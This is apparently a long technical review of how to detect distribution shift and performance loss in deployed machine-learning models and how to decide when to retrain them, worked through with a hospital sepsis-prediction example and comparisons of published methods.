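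*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends betting-based monitoring to text and other unstructured data, where developers rarely know in advance what kind of change to look for. The detector continually updates its estimate of how the new data differ. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, adaptive detectors found shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The guarantee covers the average time to a false alarm and is exact only in the limit of a large reference sample, although 30 reference examples were enough to control false alarms effectively in practice.

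### How well detectors work on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of detection methods on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating or shifting them, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, then tested for a shift at the 5% significance level using 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the share of shifts detected, averaged over five random splits of the data.

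| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the deployed classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's summary | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The best overall method is also one of the easiest to set up, since a developer already has the classifier. However, its detection rate varied widely around the average. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of small ones. The alterations were artificial, and each comparison used a single batch, so the results do not show how often the methods would raise false alarms in daily use.

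*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that checks for 14 findings. The X-rays were taken between 2016 and 2020. The model's average AUC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but an MMD test that combined an autoencoder's summary of the images with the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay.

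The researchers also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The combined test detected a 5% replacement with images from patients aged 18–35, but needed a 30% replacement for patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size also mattered. With images from male patients, the test needed a 40% replacement to detect the shift in a sample of 4,000, and did not detect even a 50% replacement in a sample of 500. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

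Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that monitoring performance is a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital cares about drift mainly because it might reduce performance, and here average performance hardly changed. A stronger reason to monitor inputs is that doing so can show when a performance estimate is out of date. Suppose the hospital checks its sepsis model on a labelled sample in which a quarter of cases are 75 or older, and keeps that proportion fixed while the share among actual cases rises to three quarters. The sample will still show a sensitivity of 0.88 when the true figure is 0.80. Input monitoring would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

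### Harmless alarms and missed failures

A large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a bank's 100,000 customers were men when it built its scorecard, and the share is now 50.5%. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed. But the PSI is only 0.0001, which would worry few bankers. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set, but this did not harm the classifier.

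Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created shifts that could not do any harm. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its final layer calculates the answers from them. Some combinations of changes to these numbers cancel out in the final layer. The researchers made six such changes to two chest X-ray classifiers, leaving every output the same to within rounding error. An MMD test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one on the outputs never did. Across 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur and altered brightness, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal numbers and 52% for the outputs.

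Both classifiers had scored below the study's minimum accuracy on this dataset, but two other models that met a similar standard gave the same result for the harmless changes. Monitoring outputs was not always better, however. Changes in the average output probability best predicted increases in the Brier score, which measures errors in predicted probabilities, while losses in AUC were best predicted by an MMD test on the internal numbers. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing what to monitor.

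WATCH reduces unnecessary alarms by adapting to mild covariate shift. When a detector that monitors only the inputs finds a change, WATCH gives more weight to reference records that resemble the new ones. It raises the main alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual after this adjustment. On medical spending data with a harmless shift, WATCH avoided the unnecessary alarms that a standard martingale raised. The researchers later found that one of their theorems needed an extra assumption, which holds in the covariate-shift setting they tested. The main alarm needs correct answers, which the sepsis model gets only after a delay.

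Conversely, a test can miss a harmful change that affects only a small subgroup. Suppose transplant patients make up 2% of the hospital's admissions but 10% of its sepsis cases, and a new drug completely changes their blood results. If the model previously caught 88% of cases in every group and now misses every case among transplant patients, its overall sensitivity falls to 0.79, below the requirement. But the change can shift the KS statistic for all patients by at most 0.02, far below the 0.061 needed with 1,000 records in each sample. The hospital would need about 9,200 records in each sample to detect it. A separate test on transplant patients would need very few records, but the hospital would have to choose that group in advance, and every extra test brings more false alarms or a stricter threshold. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method detected only 54% of shifts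 that affected a tenth of the images, even with 1,000 images.

Methods that use only the inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, such as the hospital's broader definition of sepsis. Monitoring the model's outputs does not help either, because they depend only on the inputs. In a simulated example, Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between age and the risk of sepsis without changing the ages. Their detector that used correct answers raised an alarm, but their input-only detector did not, and more records would not have helped it because the inputs had not changed.

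## Detecting a loss of performance

Tests on inputs alone cannot show how the broader definition of sepsis has affected the model's sensitivity. Measuring that requires comparing the model's alarms with correct diagnoses made after the change. These diagnoses are the most direct evidence of whether the dataset is still valid, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that such labels are often late, expensive or missing after deployment.

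The wait for true outcomes depends on the field. Clinicians may confirm sepsis within days, but a bank can wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Reviewing cases also takes skilled people's time.

### When the model changes its own labels

A sepsis model that works well changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, the model flags 88 of them, and prompt antibiotics prevent sepsis in half of those 88. The records then show only 56 cases, 44 that the model flagged and 12 that it missed. Measured sensitivity is 44/56, or 0.79, which is below the requirement even though the model has not got worse. The 44 patients in whom treatment prevented sepsis look like false alarms, and a new model trained on these records could learn that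 patients with the same early signs are at low risk.

The records can also overstate the model's sensitivity, because clinicians tend to look harder for sepsis in patients the model has flagged. If the model catches 88 of 100 cases and treatment prevents none, its true sensitivity is 0.88. But if clinicians never diagnose half of the 12 missed cases, the sensitivity calculated from the records is 88 out of 94, or 0.94.

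Statisticians treat the effect of treatment as a form of confounding, and *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) addresses this problem. The cleanest remedy would be to hide the alarms for a random share of patients and measure sensitivity in that group, but few hospitals could justify withholding a warning about a deadly illness. A more acceptable option is to record when each treatment began. Reviewers can then calculate sensitivity with and without the patients who received antibiotics before meeting the criteria for sepsis. The two results give a range, which may be wide.

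### How many labels a test needs

Even perfect labels leave room for chance. Suppose the hospital wants no more than a 5% probability of a false alarm if sensitivity is still p₀ = 0.88, and an 80% probability of an alarm if it has fallen to p₁ = 0.80. Statisticians call the second probability the test's power. The number of confirmed cases needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

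A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of draws and 0.842 in 20%. With these sensitivities, n = [(0.535 + 0.337)/0.08]², or about 119 cases. The hospital would raise an alarm if the model caught 98 or fewer of the 119. At 20 cases a month, collecting them takes six months, and a validity period has to allow for that delay.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.88 to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month |
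|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 0.80 | 119 | 6 months |
| 0.84 | 445 | 22 months |
| 0.86 | 1,708 | 7 years |

Detecting a fall in performance half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A hospital of this size could therefore detect a collapse quickly, but it would almost certainly not notice a two-point loss before conditions changed again.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model still meets its requirement. An assessor might reasonably ask for 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 0.80. If the true sensitivity is still 0.88, the hospital needs about 136 cases for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. If it has slipped to 0.84, which is still acceptable, the hospital needs about 584 cases, or 29 months of data. The choice between testing for deterioration and requiring proof of adequacy can matter more than any statistical detail, because when data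 are scarce, the first usually lets the model continue and the second usually stops it.

Showing that failures are rare takes even more data. Suppose a system must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n uses without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 failure-free trials are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,740. Even a system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble current use, so those from before a shift count only if someone can show that the shift was irrelevant.

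### Checking after every case

The hospital will want to look at the results before six months have passed, but repeatedly testing labels at the 5% level builds up false alarms just as daily tests on inputs do. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that allows continuous checking and ignores shifts that do little harm.

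They work with risk, which is the average loss per case. For the sepsis model, the loss can be 1 for each case it misses and 0 for each case it catches, so a sensitivity of 0.88 means a risk of 0.12. The test has four steps:

1. From the original labelled test set, calculate an upper bound U on the risk at certification. The probability that the true risk was higher than U is at most δ₁.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that the hospital is willing to accept.
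3. As new labels arrive, recalculate a lower bound Lₜ on the risk in use. The probability that this bound is ever above the true risk, at any time, is at most δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

Staff can check continuously because the bound in step 3 has a probability of at most δ₂ of ever being wrong, whereas an ordinary confidence bound has a new chance of being wrong each time someone recalculates it. If both bounds hold, an alarm means that the risk has risen by more than ε. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however often staff check.

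A bound can hold at all times if it comes from the kind of betting used in conformal test martingales. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of U + ε, which simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose the limit is a sensitivity of 0.80. The gambler's wealth again starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each case the model misses and by 0.875 for each case it catches. If the model misses exactly 20% of cases, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, and if it misses fewer, the average is below 1. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

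If a fault makes the model miss every case from the start, eight cases are enough to trigger an alarm, in less than two weeks. If sensitivity is 0.70 from the start, the alarm takes a little over 100 cases on average, or more than five months. Smaller drops in performance take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the loss.

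A long period of good performance can hide a later failure. When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the running risk, the average over all cases since monitoring began. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the model misses 12% of cases for a year, then suddenly 25%. Even if the hospital knew these rates exactly, the running risk would not pass 0.17 until seven and a half months after the change. The hospital could instead start a new test at every case, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts method, and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average, where δ is the error rate of each test. With δ = 0.05, that is 20 cases, or one month. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises it to 1,000 cases, or just over four years, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

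Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, treating a 10-point rise in its error rate as harmful. Of the image corruptions they applied, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a human reader. The test did not flag blurred digits, which would probably set off many drift detectors.

The size of the original test set also limits how small a rise in risk the method can detect. In one of the paper's simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the measured risk with 1,000 labelled cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, the method raised an alarm only once the lower bound on current risk was about 7.5 points above the original measurement, which is nearly the sepsis model's whole margin of 8 points.

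### Adding labels from another model

Labels made by a second model are cheap but can be wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct them. In its simplest form, their estimate is

risk = machine-labelled risk on many cases + (true risk − machine-labelled risk) on a few cases

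For example, a language model might label every patient from their notes, giving an error rate of 10% for the sepsis model. Clinicians then label a random sample of the same patients. On that sample, the sepsis model's error rate is 12% by the clinicians' labels but 8% by the language model's. The machine labels understate the error rate by 4 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all patients is 10 + 4 = 14%. This estimate is right on average however poor the machine labels are, because the random sample corrects for their bias. More accurate machine labels make the estimate vary less, which allows an earlier alarm.

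In an image test with slowly increasing noise, each time step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The risk passed the permitted level at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the true labels raised one at step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. When they monitored a language model answering questions, the risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

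A saving of 30 or 40 true labels is useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, much more than most safety assessors would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. Better machine labels led to earlier alarms in the question-answering test, where the alarm came at step 450 on average with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a small open model.

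### Estimating performance without new labels

Some methods need no new labels. They rely on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, and use old labelled cases to learn how confidence relates to accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method for estimating a model's accuracy on current cases that have no labels. It uses the model, labelled cases from the old period that the model did not train on, and the unlabelled current cases. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 old cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 900 of those cases exceed. If only 840 of 1,000 current cases exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 84%. This assumes that the share of cases above that level still matches the model's accuracy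 on current cases.

ATC often works well on images and text. Its estimates had an average error of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs for the ImageNet collection, 1.6 on Amazon reviews and 2.7 on satellite images. Averaging the model's confidence gave errors of 6.0, 2.4 and 12.8 points. But when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, as if the dogs in the training data were all terriers and the new ones all greyhounds, ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. Most of these errors are larger than the sepsis model's margin.

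ATC estimates accuracy, which says little about rare diseases. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* describes a method that also estimates sensitivity. The model's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that out of all patients given a 30% chance of sepsis, about 30% have it. If they are not, the developer first adjusts them using old labelled cases. Adding up the probabilities then gives the expected number of cases in any group:

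estimated sensitivity = sum of probabilities for flagged patients / sum of probabilities for all patients

Suppose the model flags 139 of 1,000 patients, with an average predicted probability of 0.317, and gives the other 861 an average of 0.007. It would be expected to catch about 44 cases (139 × 0.317) and miss about 6 (861 × 0.007), so its estimated sensitivity is 44/50, or 0.88. If the mix of patients changes, the probabilities and the estimate change too.

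However, covariate shift can make the model's probabilities less well calibrated. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) correct for this with a method they call PAPE. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use it to give more weight to the old records most like the new ones. They then recalibrate the model's probabilities on the weighted records and apply CBPE. They prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average error remaining in the calibrated probabilities.

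They tested the methods on 959 combinations of model and dataset from American census records. They trained the models on 2015 data and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error in standard errors, so 1 is the typical random variation in a score measured on 2,000 records. Importance weighting, another method in the comparison, recalculates the old test score with more weight on records that resemble the new ones.

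| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the old test score still holds | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Random variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so PAPE had little room to improve. For a model with 80% accuracy, PAPE's error corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points. ATC, which was designed to estimate accuracy, did worse on F1 than assuming that nothing had changed. Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software, so an independent replication would be useful. Census records two or three years apart are also a fairly easy test.

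When a disease is rare, a model trained on few positive cases tends to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one, so a single adjustment can correct its average confidence but leave it wrong for both classes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. They report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world image classification. They focus mainly on changes in how hospitals acquire images, such as a different scanner, rather than changes in what the correct answer means.

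### Why no label-free method can work for every shift

Consider two possible worlds after deployment:

A model's inputs alone cannot show whether its performance has fallen, because the same inputs could occur whether all of its answers are correct or all of them are wrong.

Worlds A and B have the same unlabelled data, model confidence and old labels, so any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate for both, even though accuracy is 100% in A and 0% in B. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, a model's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old data and the new inputs are also enough to determine P(y | x). Estimating how well the old model does is then as hard as finding the best possible new one.

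In the CBPE example, the broader definition adds 8 cases to the original 50, and the model catches 2.4 of them on average. True sensitivity falls to 46.4/58, or 0.80, but the estimate stays at 0.88 because the probabilities have not changed. NannyML acknowledges that the method does not work under concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that a model may remain confident in answers that have become wrong, and that checking its calibration requires true labels from time to time.

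Even without concept shift, an estimate can be wrong because data alone may not distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose sick and healthy patients are equally common, a blood test reads high in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and a model flags every high reading. Its sensitivity is 0.80. The share of high readings then rises from 50% to 62%. If this is label shift, sensitivity is still 0.80. If it is covariate shift, the share of patients who are sick stays at 80% among those with high readings and 20% among the rest, so sensitivity rises to 0.87.

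Some methods make less restrictive assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows label frequencies and a few of the inputs to change together. This assumption covers more real events, but it still cannot be fully checked with unlabelled data.

### Choosing what to label

In a random audit, clinicians review patients chosen at random. Among 1,000 patients they find about 50 cases of sepsis, so finding each case takes about 20 reviews, and finding the 119 cases calculated above would take about 2,400. But the audit covers all kinds of patients in proportion to their numbers, including those nobody expected to cause problems.

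A targeted audit concentrates on the patients most likely to be informative. Suppose clinicians review the 139 flagged patients and the 100 unflagged patients with the highest scores, and this group contains 49 of the 50 cases. The work falls to about five reviews per case. If the new definition then adds cases among patients with low scores, whom the clinicians no longer review, the audit finds the 46.4 cases that the model caught but only 5 that it missed. The estimated sensitivity is 0.90, but the true value is 0.80. The hospital can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of the remaining 761 patients and weighting the results. But a sample of 100 would contain less than one case on average, and each case found would count as 7.6, so the estimate would vary widely from month to month.

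| Method | Cost | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | About 20 reviews per case | Time for diagnosis, plus six months to collect 119 cases | Small subgroups; outcomes that treatment has changed |
| Targeted audit | About 5 reviews per case | Much the same, since cases arrive no faster | Failures among patients nobody reviews; outcomes that treatment has changed |
| Label-free estimate | Very low once the old labels exist | Hours or days | Concept shift; unfamiliar patients; poor calibration |

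There is much less evidence from live use than from experiments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, finds that performance monitoring relies mainly on comparing predictions with true labels, with confidence measures and auxiliary models as substitutes when labels are missing. The 2025 paper on digital health describes clinical monitoring that is still manual and based on coarse averages. The 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues used standard benchmarks, where the researchers already had the true labels and controlled when the shift began. These experiments are good evidence of how the statistics behave, but they cannot show whether a hospital would get its labels on time or act on an alarm.

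The methods work better together, because a label-free estimate can give an early warning of covariate shift while a small random audit can detect changes in the correct answers. The hospital can check the effect of a known change, such as the new definition of sepsis, more quickly. Clinicians can apply the new criteria to stored records that the model has already scored, instead of waiting six months for 119 new cases, and could find the drop to 0.80 before the definition takes effect.

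## Deciding whether to retrain

Suppose an audit suggests that the sepsis model's sensitivity has fallen from 0.88 to about 0.80. Retraining is the obvious response, but it is often the slowest because clinicians have to label new cases and an assessor may have to approve the new model. The hospital has other options, and its choice should depend on what has changed and how much harm a mistake could do.

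### Responses to an alarm

| Response | What it can repair | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Faults in the data feed | The model keeps running in the meantime |
| Recalibrate, or move the alarm threshold | Label shift; part of the harm from other shifts | Does not teach the model anything new about patients |
| Narrow the permitted use | Covariate or concept shift confined to a group that staff can identify | That group loses the model's help |
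| Return to an earlier model | A bad update, or a return to earlier conditions | The earlier model may be out of date too |
| Retrain on reweighted old data | Covariate shift and label shift | Fails if the old data lack the new kinds of case or have outdated labels |
| Retrain on new or relabelled data | All three kinds of shift | Needs enough correct labels |
| Withdraw the model | Nothing, but it ends the harm from wrong answers | Patients lose any benefit the model still provides |

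When a model's error rate rises, a hospital should normally investigate before retraining, because the cause could be a broken sensor or a real change in patients. If a laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should convert the new values to the old units, since a model retrained on the faulty records would fail once somebody fixed the data feed.

Recalibration works well when only the frequency of a disease has changed, as in the influenza example. After the hospital broadens its definition of sepsis, a lower alarm threshold would catch some of the added cases but also cause more false alarms. Narrowing the model's use suits the ageing population better. The model misses more cases among patients aged 75 or over, so the hospital could use it only for younger patients. It would then need another way to screen the older patients, who make up a growing share of its cases.

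Reweighting old records to match current conditions makes estimates less precise. If patients aged 75 or over rise from a quarter of sepsis cases to three quarters, each older case gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 1/3. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 cases weighted this way carry about as much information as 430 unweighted ones. Reweighting doesn't correct concept shift, but if clinicians relabel the stored records under the new sepsis criteria, the hospital can use them to retrain the model and to test the old one quickly.

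### When retraining is worth its cost

*Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaite, Budka and Stahl, 2015) observes that most adaptive learning methods assume an update is always desirable. It proposes judging updates by their return on investment, and later work on retraining costs builds on that idea.

Let C be the cost of retraining, B the loss from keeping a stale model after a harmful shift, and p the probability that such a shift has happened. If retraining repairs all the damage, the costs with C = 10 and B = 50 are:

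| Decision | Harmful shift | No harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the model | 50 | 0 |

Retraining always costs C, while keeping the model costs pB on average. Retraining is therefore cheaper when pB > C, or

p > C/B = 10/50 = 0.2

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives the rule in this form. A companion paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), sets the threshold at

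c_churn / (c_churn + c_wait)

These two costs are excess losses, the amount by which each mistake costs more than the right decision. Retraining needlessly costs 10 instead of 0, so c_churn = C = 10. Waiting after a harmful shift costs 50 instead of 10, so c_wait = B − C = 40. The threshold is then C/(C + B − C) = C/B = 0.2, as before. Using the full 50 for c_wait would lower the threshold to 10/60, or about 0.17, and lead to retraining too readily.

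B should include only the loss that retraining would prevent. If the stale model costs 5 a month for ten months, but a new model takes four months to prepare, retraining saves 30 instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 10/30, or 0.33. B should also exclude any loss that arises because the task has become harder even for a model trained on current data, as in the experiment on politicians' tweets.

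The probability p is also easy to misjudge, because an alarm at the 5% significance level does not mean a 95% chance of a shift. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 1% of months, and a monthly test catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. After an alarm, the probability of a harmful shift is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.14

This probability is below the 0.2 threshold, so the hospital should not retrain on the alarm alone. If harmful shifts occurred in 5% of months, the probability after the same alarm would be 0.46, well above the threshold. Katz recommends assuming a higher probability of change around known events, such as a new policy, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

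The rule also assumes that the hospital must either retrain now or never retrain. Suppose p is 0.3, and one more week of labels would show whether the shift is real. The delay costs 2 if the shift is real, and retraining costs 10. Waiting a week and then retraining only if necessary costs 0.3 × (2 + 10) = 3.6 on average, compared with 10 for retraining now. The hospital should therefore wait, even though p is above the threshold. Katz acknowledges that his one-step rule leaves out the value of waiting.

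### Schedules, alarms and costs compared

Developers can retrain on a schedule, after an alarm, or when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the first two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrains and a delay before each new model took over. The synthetic streams had 10,000 cases, with a change in the correct answers halfway through, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains. One alarm policy retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used the ADWIN drift detector. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

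| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also performed best on two sets of real records to which Dasari added artificial drift. On network-intrusion data, it reached 84.4%, compared with 75.8% for the error threshold, 71.2% for ADWIN and 28.7% without retraining. On loan defaults, it reached 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the error threshold, 69.2% for ADWIN and 48.9% without retraining. Each real dataset supplied only three different streams, so the synthetic results are statistically stronger. Even in the synthetic tests, the error threshold's lead under recurring change could have been due to chance.

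The alarm policies did worse than the schedule mostly because of when they used their retraining budgets. With the shortest delay in the main experiment, the error threshold used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and none after it. Under gradual change, ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget. After a sudden change, a longer delay raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. No retrain could start while another was in progress, so the longer delay saved part of the budget for later. A minimum gap between retrains might therefore remove much of the schedule's advantage.

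The error threshold may also have been too strict for fixed models. Dasari set it at a 27% error rate, based on an average error of 23.8% before the change. That average is close to the error rate of about 23% for models that learned from every new case. For those models, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference. But they received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which the hospital could not arrange.

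Delay can also reduce the number of retrains a schedule completes. If 20 retrains are planned at intervals of 500 cases and the delay is 520 cases, each retrain is still in progress when the next is due. Every second one is therefore skipped, leaving about ten.

Katz reached a less favourable conclusion about schedules. His simulations compared a fixed model with a shadow model, a copy that kept learning from new data. One policy retrained when the gap between the two became unusually large for the fixed model's age. Across 72 scenarios with shifts, this policy's combined cost of retraining and prediction loss was always lower than that of a tuned schedule, and averaged 32% less. Its cost was lower than that of a tuned CUSUM detector in 58 scenarios, but averaged only 2.5% less. Over 200 periods without a shift, the schedule retrained about 47 times, CUSUM 8 times and the gap policy 1.4 times.

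The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Katz's policies had no fixed budget, and he tuned them on simulated shifts of the same kinds as those in the test. A hospital cannot tune an alarm on a definition of sepsis that nobody has written yet. His data also came from a simple linear model, for which the gap can be calculated exactly. A schedule requires much less knowledge about the shift, which helps when past shifts are a poor guide to future ones.

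Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the performance of both the current model and models not yet trained. Their method then chooses when to retrain so as to keep down

α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. If one period's new data change the error rate by at most L on any later test, they prove that the best plan over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With T = 12 months and L = 0.01, this rules out retraining altogether if α is above 1.21. General estimates of L are too loose to help, so a developer would need estimates from similar models.

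Regol and colleagues report that their method consistently beat existing ones on five real and two synthetic datasets. They also found that shift detectors work well as triggers when retraining is cheap but trigger it far too often when it is expensive. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) similarly attributes many unnecessary retrains to detectors' false alarms. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) combines several drift measures into one trigger. In a smaller comparison, this trigger matched a fixed schedule's 75% accuracy with an average of 1.4 retrains instead of 3. A model that was never retrained scored 69%.

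### Retrain, alert or go back

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy with more options, called RAR. RAR retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If there is an alarm but another condition isn't met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. Each new model goes through a trial, called a canary, in which it handles a fifth of incoming cases and then all of them while the system compares it with the old model. If the new model does clearly worse or the incoming data look corrupted, RAR restores the old one.

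The researchers compared RAR with six other policies on eight real data streams and five that they altered to add drift or corruption. Labels arrived 800 cases late. Each policy earned one point per correct prediction and lost points for each retrain, alert and rollback. The researchers had expected RAR to score best in general, but when the penalty for a retrain equaled the loss from one prediction error, the simpler policies did better. Retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the highest average score, or tied for it, on every stream.

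RAR did better when each retrain was counted as equal to a larger number of errors. On four of the 13 streams, it beat the schedule, the alarm policy and never retraining, but only within certain ranges of errors per retrain. The lowest range was 41 to 1,013 and the widest was 162 to 1,984. Below these ranges, frequent retraining was worthwhile, and above them, never retraining was best. Twelve of the 13 streams came from only five original datasets, so the results are weaker evidence than 13 independent tests would be. When the researchers tried a second type of model on five streams, the alarm policy overtook RAR on one of them.

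Another policy in the comparison applied a version of the cost rule. After an alarm, it multiplied the estimated loss of accuracy by the number of cases expected before the next alarm, and retrained if the result was at least the cost of a retrain. For example, a 5-point loss over 2,700 cases means 135 extra errors, which would justify a retrain costing 100 errors but not one costing 200. This policy beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain cost 10 errors or fewer. At 1,000 errors per retrain, it beat RAR on seven streams and did worse on five. On one of those five, it almost stopped retraining and its accuracy fell to 42.5%, partly because its estimate of how long the loss would last was too low. The cost rule needs a realistic estimate of B, and the number of cases expected before the next alarm was a poor substitute.

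The canary trials often did more harm than good. When one retraining counted the same as one error, RAR scored higher on 11 of the 13 streams without the trial, even though removing it also removed any chance of a rollback. The trials rejected or delayed many new models that would have helped. This is a reason to avoid long trials where errors do little harm and the old model is clearly failing, but a hospital might still accept the delay to avoid putting a dangerous model into use.

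### When retraining does harm

A new model can be worse than the old one if it learns from too little data. In Dasari's loan data, models that learned from every case scored 71.5% without full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining, because each retrain discarded what the model had learned and started again from a small sample of recent loans. If the hospital retrained on only the last three months, the new model would learn from about 60 sepsis cases, compared with about 720 in the original three years.

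A temporary shift may end before the new model is ready. One stream in Sadeghian and colleagues' test switched between old and new conditions every 2,253 cases, while RAR needed about 6,390 cases to detect a change, retrain and complete the trial. In 25 of 30 runs, RAR scored lower than a model that never changed. Frequent retraining did better on that stream. If the same conditions return each year, the hospital could also keep a winter model and a summer model instead of training a new one each time.

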